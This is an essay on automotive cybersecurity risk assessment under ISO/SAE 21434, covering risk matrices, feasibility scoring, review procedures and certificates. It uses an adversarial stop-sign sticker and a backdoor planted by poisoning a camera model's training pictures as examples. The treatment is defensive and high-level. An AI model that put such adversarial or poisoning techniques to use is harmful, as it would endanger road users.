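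Organisations also use other matrices. Abouelnaga and Jakobs apply one that gives a risk value of 5 for major impact with high feasibility and 3 for major impact with low feasibility, each one point higher than in the standard's example. A risk value is therefore hard to interpret without the matrix that produced it.

### What the impact rating leaves out

The safety impact comes from the HARA's severity class alone, so S3 becomes "severe" whatever the exposure and controllability. The HARA itself combines all three ratings to determine the ASIL. Adding the class numbers reproduces the ASIL table of ISO 26262: a sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower means quality management. A hazard with S3, E4 and C3 therefore gets ASIL D and one with S3, E1 and C1 gets no ASIL, but both enter the TARA as severe.

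*Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) writes the ASIL as a product of the three ratings, which works only as shorthand. S3, E4 and C1 multiply to 12, as do S2, E3 and C2, but the table gives ASIL B for the first set and ASIL A for the second.

Leaving out exposure is reasonable when rating an attack. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes the ISO 26262 definition of exposure, which concerns situations that are hazardous if "coincident with the failure mode". If a car spends 1% of its driving time in such a situation, only about one random fault in a hundred occurs there. An attacker who can trigger the fault remotely can wait for that situation, so its rarity no longer reduces the risk by a factor of a hundred.

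An attacker using the sticker has less control. The sticker acts only at a stop sign, where a misreading is dangerous, but the attacker cannot control when a crossing car arrives. Suppose 200 cars with this camera pass each day, 24% fail to brake, and crossing traffic is close enough for a collision in 5% of cases. The expected number of collisions is then 200 × 0.24 × 0.05 = 2.4 a day if no driver intervenes. The attacker can raise the 5% by choosing a busier junction. A condition that the attacker can neither arrange nor wait for, such as rare weather during a single planned trip, makes access harder and belongs under window of opportunity.

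Omitting controllability is a greater loss, because it can differ between attacks with the same severity. An attentive driver can still read a sign with a sticker on it but not one covered by a bin bag, and in a driverless car nobody can brake in either case. The TARA rates the impact as severe in all these situations.

A team using ISO/SAE 21434 can record the controllability class next to the impact rating and use it to rank risks that have the same risk value. The team should assess controllability under attack conditions, because an attacker may choose a junction where a hedge hides crossing traffic until it is too late to brake.

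### Why feasibility should not change an integrity level

Lowering the braking function from ASIL C to ASIL B because attacks on its camera are difficult would weaken its protection against software mistakes and hardware failures, with no compensating gain. The ASIL determines how carefully developers guard against these faults, which occur just as often however difficult the attack is.

A feasibility rating cannot replace a failure rate either, because it does not measure how often an attack causes failures. The sticker attack scores 15 points whether nobody ever puts up a sticker or one person puts one up at the junction described above and causes 48 failures to brake every day.

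High feasibility does not justify raising the ASIL, because measures against random faults may do nothing against an attack. For example, a lockstep processor runs the same program on two cores and compares the results. Breier and Hou cite experiments in which lockstep processors certified to ASIL D were susceptible to deliberately injected faults. These processors would help even less against the sticker, since both cores would receive the same image and produce the same wrong answer.

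ISO/SAE 21434 has separate cybersecurity assurance levels, CAL1 to CAL4, which set how rigorous the security work must be. In the annex's example, the level depends on the impact and the attack vector. Severe impact with a physical vector gives CAL2, the lowest level for severe impact. A team that classed the sticker attack as physical would lower both its risk value and the rigour of the tests that might show the rating to be wrong.

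The safety team still needs the TARA's results. If the sticker attack is credible, the team should not assume that two cameras using the same model fail independently.

### Several attack paths to one hazard

The risk value takes into account only the highest path rating, so closing nine of ten equally easy paths leaves it unchanged. A team that wants to show progress has to report the remaining paths along with the risk value.

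Tools now automate this aggregation. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DefenseWeaver, which uses language models to draw attack trees and rate each step on the five factors. If an attacker has to complete several steps, the tool takes the highest score for each factor. If any one of several steps is enough, it keeps the step with the lowest total score.

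Taking the highest score avoids counting the same expert twice, but it is wrong for elapsed time. Two consecutive three-week steps take six weeks and should score 17, but the tool would score them 4, the same as a single step.

Keeping only the step with the lowest sum can also discard the easiest path. Suppose an attacker can obtain a pattern in a day in either of two ways, but then needs further trials that bring the total to just under a month.

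| Step | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern from an expert with standard equipment | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Pattern from a proficient attacker with specialised equipment | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Trials by a proficient attacker with specialised equipment | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

The tool would keep the expert's pattern because 6 is less than 7. Combined with the trials, that pattern gives 4 + 6 + 4 = 14, which means medium feasibility. The other pattern gives 4 + 3 + 4 = 11, which means high feasibility, because the trials already need the specialised equipment and it is counted only once. The risk value for severe harm should therefore be 5 instead of 4. The tool should compare complete paths before it drops any of them.

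The team can safely leave out a path that another path dominates, but a path doesn't dominate another just because its sum is lower. A path in which an expert makes the sticker in one month has a lower sum than one in which a proficient attacker takes two months, but it requires more expertise, so neither path dominates the other.

Breier and Hou distinguish remediable from inherent dominance. Dominance is remediable if a control within the product can remove the easier path or make it harder. For example, an attack through an open debug port dominates a laboratory attack that extracts the same key. Once the manufacturer closes the port, the laboratory attack may be the easiest one left and needs its own rating. Dominance is inherent if no control within the product can change it, or if the organisation has accepted the risk of the easier path.

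A map of stop signs inside the car would make the bin bag's dominance over the sticker remediable. The dominance may seem inherent if the car relies on its camera alone, because the carmaker cannot guard every sign. After adding the map, the team would have to rate the sticker again and check whether the map defeats it too or whether the car follows the camera when the camera and map disagree.

### One attack on a whole fleet

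The matrix has no level above severe, so an attack that could kill the occupants of one car gets the same impact rating as one that could kill the occupants of every car of that model. This is partly because, as Fowler (2022) notes, the standard's TARA takes the viewpoint of the affected road users, and the number of others in danger makes no difference to the person in the car.

Two attacks can have the same risk value even if one endangers many more cars. In the earlier examples, putting up a ready-made pattern that works on the camera scores 1, and poisoning the training pictures at an unprotected labelling contractor scores 11. Both scores count as high feasibility, so both attacks have a risk value of 5 if the result is a missed stop sign. The pattern endangers cars at the junction where somebody sticks it, but the poisoned model goes into every car that receives the software, and people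 in many towns could trigger it on the same day.

EVITA's extra severity class for deaths in several vehicles would separate the two attacks only if the team rates the likely extent of the harm rather than the worst conceivable case, because a ready-made pattern can also spread once it is online.

Breier and Hou do not change the impact rating but ask for stronger evidence of resistance when an attack can spread to other units. This directs the testing budget to fleet-wide attacks without changing their risk value. They also warn against counting an attack's reach twice. If all cars share a key, the attacker can study any unit from the parts market, so the lower score for window of opportunity already accounts for the reach.

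Giving each car its own key confines the damage to one car. Camera models have no equally simple protection, because cars of one type normally run the same model and attacks can transfer between different models. The carmaker can limit how many cars receive a poisoned model by releasing new software to a small part of the fleet first, but this helps only if someone triggers and notices the backdoor before the wider release.

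The team should therefore write the number of cars at risk next to the risk value. The standard also allows additional impact categories, so the company can rate the cost of a recall separately.

### Other rules for the same case

Medical device manufacturers in the United States face a similar decision. Under the Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance for devices already on the market, they compare the exploitability of a vulnerability with the severity of the harm to patients and classify the risk as "controlled" or "uncontrolled". An uncontrolled risk requires action. If the sticker were rated this way, its harm would be in the top class, catastrophic, and medium exploitability would make the risk uncontrolled on most readings.

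This rule leads directly to a decision and doesn't require an estimate of attack frequency, but it leaves the boundary between the two results largely to the manufacturer. The guidance also suggests using CVSS to rate exploitability, which brings back the problem of access. A rater who classed the sticker attack as physical would get a low exploitability score and could then argue that the risk is controlled.

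A severity-first rule ignores feasibility for the worst harms, so a manufacturer has to treat the risk from any attack that could kill, however difficult the attack is. According to Dantas and colleagues, the draft of ISO/SAE 21434 made the feasibility rating an optional input to the treatment decision, which left room for such a rule. The rule has to define "treat" as avoiding or reducing the risk, because the standard also counts accepting a risk as treatment.

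The main argument for it is that feasibility is the less reliable of the two ratings. One extra month changed the sticker's feasibility rating from 4 to 2, while its severity stayed the same. The usual objection is cost, and Yang and colleagues provide figures for estimating it. Their tool rated 101 threat scenarios for one vehicle network, and none had negligible impact.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
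|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Major | 9 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Moderate | 24 | 1 | 17 | 2 |

With the example matrix, 37 of the scenarios have a risk value of 3 or more. A severity-first rule would add the seven severe scenarios with very low feasibility, which is 19% more scenarios and a modest amount of extra work. The ratings come from a language model and cover one network, so the increase could be quite different elsewhere.

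A stronger objection is that the rule gives assessors an incentive to lower the severity rating, because changing "severe" to "major" would remove the obligation. The rule also sets no order of treatment. A company with 22 severe scenarios still has to decide which to treat first, and feasibility is a sensible basis for that decision.

The supplement ISO/SAE PAS 8475 takes a third approach, targeted attack feasibility, which Breier and Hou describe as the feasibility an attack should have once the security controls are in place. For the sticker, the target could be "low or below", meaning at least 20 points. The attack currently scores 15, so developers know they must make it harder, and testers know what to check.

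Such a target is useful in a contract between a carmaker and a camera supplier, but it can also encourage changes that add points without making attacks much harder. Examples are a filter that lengthens the expert's work to just over one month, and secrecy about documents the attacker does not need. The target therefore has to apply to every attack path, and the supplier should support the points with test results.

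The next table compares the rules for severe harm. The matrix row assumes treatment from a risk value of 3.

| Rule | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example matrix | no treatment | treatment | treatment | treatment |
| US medical device guidance | manufacturer's judgement | manufacturer's judgement | probably uncontrolled | uncontrolled |
| Severity first | treatment | treatment | treatment | treatment |
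| Target "low or below" | met | met | missed | missed |

The rules differ mainly on the left of the table, where a rating depends most on unproven claims that the product resists attack. When the harm could be fatal, the best way to combine feasibility and severity is to require treatment in every case, use feasibility to set the order of treatment, and state a target for the developers.

The railway specification CLC/TS 50701 takes a milder severity-first approach. In its example matrix, which Unger and colleagues reproduce, the risk is at least medium when the impact is highest, even at the lowest likelihood. By contrast, the railway scheme they use for their own project rates every risk as low when the feasibility is lowest, even if the impact is severe.

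### Whether detection lowers the risk

None of these rules considers whether the car would notice the attack. The adjustment for stealth by ud din and Ahmed does so through an additional factor in the example formula:

R = 1 + I · F · E

E is the share of attacked data samples that the best monitor misses.

Their own lane-keeping simulation shows that this factor lowers the risk of easily detected attacks too far. In the fuzzing attack, which replaces the measured lane position with random values, the monitors flagged nearly every sample, so the formula gives a risk of 1.01 instead of 5. The car still strayed up to 24.88 m from its intended course and was outside its lane for 9.01 of the 9.6 seconds under attack, because nothing in the simulation responded to the alarms.

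The car was inside its lane for only about 0.6 seconds of the attack, which left far less time than a distracted driver needs to take over. An automatic response could be faster, but the monitors raised false alarms on 1% of normal samples, or about ten every second at 1,000 samples per second. The car cannot brake at every alarm, so it has to wait for several in a short period, which uses up part of the 0.6 seconds.

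E is also measured per sample, but the decision concerns whole attacks. A monitor that flags 20% of the samples gets E = 0.8, which hardly reduces the calculated risk. Yet it may raise hundreds of alarms within two seconds, which could be enough to stop a slow attack with a good rule for combining them.

A better factor would count only the attacks that end safely:

R = 1 + I · F · (1 − d · s)

Here d is the share of attacks that the system detects early enough to respond, and s is the share of those responses that prevent the harm. For the fuzzing attack as simulated, s is 0 and R stays at 5. If tests showed that d and s were both 0.9, R would be 1 + 4 · 0.19 = 1.76. This version is a suggestion and has no record of use.

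The deadline for recognising the sticker depends on the car's braking distance. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 m per second and needs about 19 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². If the detector and the brakes take one second to react, the detector has to recognise the sticker at least 33 m before the stop line. If it recognises every sticker but only at 15 m, its detection rate is 100% but the car still can't stop at the line, though braking late may make a collision less violent.

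The car's response to a suspected attack can be dangerous too. If the car brakes hard whenever it suspects a manipulated sign, an attacker can cause rear-end collisions by putting a conspicuous pattern beside a motorway. The team should assess this as a separate threat scenario. It should also leave detection out of the formula if the feasibility rating already includes the work of evading the detector.

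### Criticism of risk matrices

Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known critique of risk matrices, compares matrix ratings with risk calculated as frequency times severity. Typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously rank less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They gave very different risks the same rating and sometimes rated the smaller risk higher. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

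Some of this is easy to reproduce with the ISO/SAE example. Yang and colleagues rated 101 scenarios, which form 5,050 pairs. In 1,283 of these pairs, about a quarter, both scenarios have the same risk value. Such ties do little harm if the team has other information for ranking the scenarios.

Wrong rankings are more serious. Suppose one attack could kill a single driver and scores 13 points, and another could kill 50 people on a bus and scores 14. Both have severe impact, but the attack on the driver has high feasibility and a risk value of 5, while the attack on the bus has medium feasibility and a risk value of 4. The less harmful attack ranks higher because of a one-point difference, which is well within the disagreement between raters.

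The impact scale has similar jumps. Ud din and Ahmed rated an excursion from the lane as S3 if it lasted a second or more and S2 if it was shorter. One of their attacks, which blocks the position data, kept the car out of its lane for 1.02 seconds. If the excursion had been 0.03 seconds shorter, the impact would have been major and the matrix value would have been 4 instead of 5.

It is unclear whether Cox's worst case applies to vehicles. It would probably apply if developers protected the most dangerous functions best. The 101 scenarios show no clear pattern in either direction, as feasibility was high for 9% of the severe scenarios, 40% of the major ones and 5% of the moderate ones.

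Cox also showed that a matrix can reliably separate the largest risks from the smallest only if no cell in the top category borders a cell in the bottom category. The example matrix breaks this condition if a team treats values of 3 and above as the top category and accepts risks rated 1 as the bottom category, because moderate impact with high feasibility (3) is next to negligible impact with high feasibility (1). The condition holds if the top category starts at 4.

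Defenders of matrices reply that the alternative is often no calculation, because the frequencies are missing. This reply is especially strong for attacks. Cox measured a matrix's errors by assuming a true frequency for each hazard, and nobody knows that frequency for the sticker attack. Defenders also point out that a matrix makes engineers and managers discuss harm and difficulty separately, and that its results are easy to explain.

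The lack of frequencies also weakens the defence, because a team cannot find out how often its matrix ranks two attacks in the wrong order. The formula has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Multiplying 2 by 1.5 suggests that "severe" is twice as bad as "moderate", and no measurement supports that ratio.

Other researchers accept much of the criticism and try to improve the design of risk matrices. In *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices*, Nijs Jan Duijm (2015) gives advice on scaling the categories and proposes a diagram with continuous scales as an alternative. A TARA team could plot the attack potential sum on one axis and the expected number of casualties on the other. The diagram would then show that the attacks on the driver and the bus are similarly difficult but differ greatly in expected casualties.

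A team can also rank attacks without combining the two ratings. It sorts the threat scenarios by severity, then by the number of people at risk, and finally by the attack potential sum. The bus attack comes before the attack on the single driver. Among attacks that endanger the same number of people at one junction, the bin bag, with 1 point, comes before the computed sticker, with 15.

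## Reviewing ratings as attacks improve

The computed sticker scores 15 points only as long as nobody publishes an easier way to make one. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* points out that raters judge elapsed time against what experts know on the day of the rating. The expertise an attack requires also depends on that knowledge, so a rating needs a date. Cars can stay in service for well over a decade, so a team may have to redo a rating several times even if the product has not changed.

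In one of the paper's examples, a supplier's evaluation shows that a car's security module resists power analysis. The attack scores 27, which gives very low feasibility and a risk value of 2 for severe harm. If someone publishes a power analysis attack on that family of modules, the supplier's summary is no longer enough. Until there are new tests, the team must use the follower's score of 8, which gives high feasibility and a risk value of 5.

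### How far one change can move a rating

In Annex G, shortening an attack from "up to six months" to "up to one month" removes 13 points (17 − 4). The effect on the risk value depends on the starting sum. The risk values below are for severe impact in the example matrix.

| Sum with up to six months | Sum with up to one month | Change in feasibility | Change in risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–19 | 4–6 | medium to high | 4 to 5 |
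| 20–24 | 7–11 | low to high | 3 to 5 |
| 25–26 | 12–13 | very low to high | 2 to 5 |
| 27–32 | 14–19 | very low to medium | 2 to 4 |
| 33–37 | 20–24 | very low to low | 2 to 3 |
| 38 or more | 25 or more | none | none |

An attack with 25 or 26 points can therefore go from the lowest rating to the highest in one step. Other factors can have a similar effect, for example, when the lane-keeping attack by ud din and Ahmed no longer needed the design data.

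It helps to record how many points an attack can lose before its rating changes. For the sticker this margin is only 2 points.

### A review procedure

1. For each factor, write down the assumption behind the points and the evidence for it.
2. Name an event that would make the assumption false.
3. Make one person responsible for noticing that event, and agree which sources they check.
4. When the event occurs, re-rate the whole attack path and compare it with the other paths to the same threat scenario.
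5. Recompute the risk value.
6. Decide on treatment and record the decision, even if nothing changes.

The next table is a record for the sticker attack, with illustrative values, events and roles. The attacker uses a public substitute model and tests patterns on a camera unit.

| Factor | Points | Assumption | Event that would overturn it | Who watches | Points afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
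| Elapsed time | 4 | computing and bench trials take three weeks | published code works on this camera | perception engineer | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | the attacker has to adapt the method to this camera | a proficient engineer succeeds with public tools or an AI agent | test team | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | a public substitute model is enough | none, since the score is already 0 | – | 0 |
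| Window of opportunity | 1 | the attacker needs a few minutes at a public sign | a pattern works from private ground beside the road | perception engineer | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | feeding pictures into the camera unit takes special hardware | a cheap adapter goes on sale | hardware buyer | 0 |

The record also needs the date, the camera's software version, the sum (15), the feasibility (medium), the margin (2) and the risk value (4). The engineer who watches for published code has to read research papers and code repositories, because the CVE list will probably never have an entry for the sticker.

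Some events affect several rows. If the model's weights leak and the team changes only the points for knowledge, the attack that used the design data falls from 22 points to 15, which is what the path through a public model already scores. But an attacker who has the weights also no longer depends on transfer. If that shortens the work to a week, the sum is 12 and the feasibility is high.

A model update is another such event, because test results apply to the version the team tested. In an example from conventional software, Yang and colleagues examined the same route to the door control unit in two cars. One car's gateway ran an old version of a cryptographic library with a known flaw, while the other had a newer version but an open debug interface. The feasibility was medium for the first car and high for the second, so a rating that doesn't specify the software version can easily be applied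 to the wrong product.

If someone publishes code that is said to work on this camera, the team should immediately use the follower's 9 points, which raises the risk value to 5 for now, and then test the code. If the code fails a proper test, the team can restore the 15 points.

The team also needs to record the attack paths it excludes. Breier and Hou exclude one attack by compromised software because the chip in their example has no clock or voltage regulator that software can control. They record this as a cybersecurity claim, which is the standard's term for a documented reason for retaining or sharing a risk, and reopen it if the chip changes. They also reopen decisions when the team considers a new kind of attacker, or when the product gains a new key or security decision. A comparable list for a machine learning component would contain every model version, its training data sources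 and the car lines that share it.

### Fixed dates, events or the end of service life

A yearly review is easy to plan and audit. But if the triggering event is equally likely on any day, the review comes an average of six months after it.

Reviewing a rating when an event occurs is faster, provided that somebody notices the event, but it can miss gradual progress. Suppose an expert needs seven weeks for the sticker, which gives 28 points and very low feasibility, and better tools shorten the work by 5% a month. After ten months the attack takes less than a month, so the total falls to 15 points and the feasibility rises to medium, although no single improvement was worth reporting.

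The team can also rate the attack in advance, based on the knowledge attackers may have when the last cars leave the road. Breier and Hou's practice of rating the follower comes close to this. The sticker attack would then get 9 points and a high feasibility rating from the start. However, many attacks would look equally easy, and nobody can check the forecast of attackers' knowledge when the rating is due.

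How far ahead to look depends on the product. For smartcards, ENISA suggests a general limit of three to five years, beyond which an attack is too slow to be practical because issuers normally replace a generation of cards in that time, but it prefers to decide case by case. If the issuer blocks a lost card within days, an attack that takes a week is useless, but one that extracts a key shared by all cards may still be useful even if it takes a year. A camera model shared by a whole fleet resembles the second case, and cars stay in use longer than smartcards.

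The three approaches work best together. The advance rating should guide choices that are hard to reverse after sale, such as which camera and processor to use and whether the car can store a map. Events should trigger reviews of the software, with a yearly review to catch gradual change. Monitoring usually stops when the manufacturer's support ends, but the cars stay on the road, so the last review should assume that working attack code will become public.

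### Monitoring duties and certificates

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a manufacturer can monitor the claims on which it based a decision to retain a risk. UN Regulation No. 155 legally requires carmakers to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, as Yang and colleagues explain. In practice, according to *PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023), manufacturers typically return to the TARA during production when somebody finds a vulnerability in the field. Because events trigger these reviews, they have the weakness just described.

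EUCC, the European certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, has more formal rules. Laboratories write their findings, verdicts and justifications in an evaluation technical report, as defined in the regulation on EUR-Lex (2025). ENISA requires evaluators to include justifications for the value of each factor in this report, so a later evaluator can check them.

Under the annex reproduced by Lexaris, a certificate holder can request a review when the certificate expires in less than nine months, when the product or something affecting its security has changed, or when the holder wants the laboratory to repeat the vulnerability assessment against current attacks. An amendment of December 2025, available on EUR-Lex, covers unchanged products whose threat environment has changed. If the product passes re-assessment, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with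 a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

The scheme also updates its rating guidance. ENISA must revise its smartcard document "whenever needed", and the June 2023 and February 2025 versions followed new editions of the industry guidance it is based on. TÜV Rheinland's *Draft Commission Implementing Regulation Amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* lists five revised documents, including the smartcard document and the attack potential guidance for hardware devices with security boxes. The smartcard revision was ready in February 2025 but the amendment dates from December, so new guidance can take most of a year to become binding. A TARA team can change its own tables sooner, for instance when ISO/IEC 25959 is published.

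### Deciding whether a new vulnerability affects a certificate

Certificates typically last five years and apply to one version of a product in one configuration. During that time, researchers may find many vulnerabilities in the product. A vulnerability is "residual" if exploiting it requires a higher attack potential than the product is certified to withstand, and a residual vulnerability does not endanger the certificate. At AVA_VAN.4, for example, the product must withstand attackers with Moderate attack potential. A vulnerability with 21 points is residual, but if a new tool lowers the score to 18, it is no longer residual.

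Scoring every vulnerability by hand takes time. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, propose estimating the attack potential from the CVSS exploitability value E. Their better version is a straight line between the two extremes:

A = 24.77 − 6.37 · E

They tested it on 20 vulnerabilities that one evaluator at the Italian cybersecurity agency had scored. The estimated level was right for 12, too low for four and too high for four. With so few cases, the true share of correct estimates could be between about 36% and 81%.

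By Malacario and colleagues' own definition of "residual", an overestimate is the more serious error, because it can make a dangerous vulnerability look residual, and then nobody checks it. They consider it the less serious error because they think an evaluator would at worst check a vulnerability unnecessarily.

The formula also tracks change poorly. Malacario and colleagues link the maturity of exploit code to time, expertise, knowledge and equipment, but leave it out of the final calculation, so the estimate does not change when somebody publishes a working exploit. For the sticker, the formula gives 21.5 points (High) if the access is rated physical and 14.5 (Moderate) if the roadside counts as adjacent. At AVA_VAN.4, that choice would decide whether the certificate is in danger. The method could help sort ordinary software flaws, but an evaluator should check every result near a boundary.

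### Ratings from a language model

DefenseWeaver, the tool by Yang and colleagues, makes frequent re-rating practical. It took about 26 seconds per case, compared with 36 minutes for a human expert. To score an attack step, its language model looks up similar steps in a collection of about 5,000 expert scores. When a user corrects a score, the correction goes into the collection immediately.

The lookup can also preserve old errors. If the closest match dates from before an attack became public, the model starts from an outdated score. Each score should therefore be recorded with its date and the event that would make it invalid.

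The validation covers the attack paths better than the ratings. Yang and colleagues report that penetration tests confirmed 11 paths in four cars. In two of these, however, the testers could connect to a debug port but not read the software because it was protected. They selected paths with at least medium feasibility for testing, so the tests could not reveal an easy attack that the tool had wrongly rated as hard. Seven specialists also compared the tool's attack trees with human ones on logic, redundancy, novelty, detail and fit with the system, but did not check the accuracy of the scores.

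A better test would give the tool only information from before a certain date, then add a newly published attack and ask for new ratings. Several experts would rate the same attacks without seeing the tool's answers. Until such a test exists, the tool is useful for finding ratings that may need review, and a person should approve every change.

### Ratings tuned to attackers' interest

Oberti and colleagues adjust the standard's feasibility weights according to how much attention an attack receives on Twitter. They do this only for attacks that the vehicle's owner wants, such as engine tuning. The attack-vector-based approach gives a very low rating to reprogramming an engine control unit by physical access, but the adjusted weights rated it higher because people discussed it often. When they used only recent posts, an attack through the diagnostic port ranked above the physical one, so the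 result depends on the period chosen.

They also estimate how much money an attacker could profitably invest. For removing the exhaust filter from excavators in Europe, they assume 1,406 buyers a year, a profit of €310 per device and three competing sellers:

1,406 × 310 / 3 ≈ €145,000

The product should then withstand an investment of that size. The figure would be about €436,000 with a single seller, so it depends heavily on a guess about competition.

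Oberti and colleagues call the framework preliminary. They still have to automate its validation and filter out fake posts, which attackers could use to manipulate the ratings. A more basic problem is that the number of posts, like the number of recorded incidents, is evidence of motivation and should not change the points. But a post with working code makes an attack easier, so social media are still a reasonable place to look for events that trigger a review.

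### Evidence for lowering a rating

Attackers keep the methods they have learned, so an unchanged product rarely becomes harder to attack. There are exceptions, for example when a company revokes stolen credentials. Usually a feasibility rating should fall only because somebody has improved the product, and the evidence should be stronger than for raising it. A credible report is enough to raise a rating provisionally. To lower one, the team should be able to show that:

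- the defence is running in the cars to which the new rating applies, while cars without the update keep the old rating
- testers who knew how the defence works adapted their attacks to it
- they also looked for paths around the defence
- somebody other than its developers carried out or reviewed the tests.

Suppose the carmaker retrains the sign recognition model. Before the update, the bench attack, rated at 15 points, made the car miss the sign in 24 of 100 approaches, well above the team's 10% threshold. The team can exclude this attack with 95% confidence if it succeeds in at most four of 100 new, independent approaches. Five successes would still be compatible with a rate just above 10%. If the attack that uses the design data is then the easiest one left above the threshold, the sum rises from 15 to 22, the feasibility falls to low and the risk value drops from 4 to 3.

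The team needs separate evidence to award points for a longer attack. If an expert gives up after three weeks, the team knows only that the attack takes more than three weeks, and the actual time may still fall within the bracket worth 4 points. ENISA expects evaluators to rarely spend more than three months attacking a product, and allows them to extrapolate from measured results, but not from intuition or a lucky success. For example, the new model might require three times as many bench trials, which would extend the attack from three weeks to nine and raise the time score to 17. But an attacker with three camera units could run the trials in parallel and still finish in three weeks, so the extra 13 points would be unjustified.

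In the security module example, Breier and Hou accept the supplier's written summary because each car has its own keys and the evaluation covered the same module in the same configuration. For the sticker, a lower rating must be based on tests that the team can inspect. After the next model update, that rating is suspended until the team repeats the tests.
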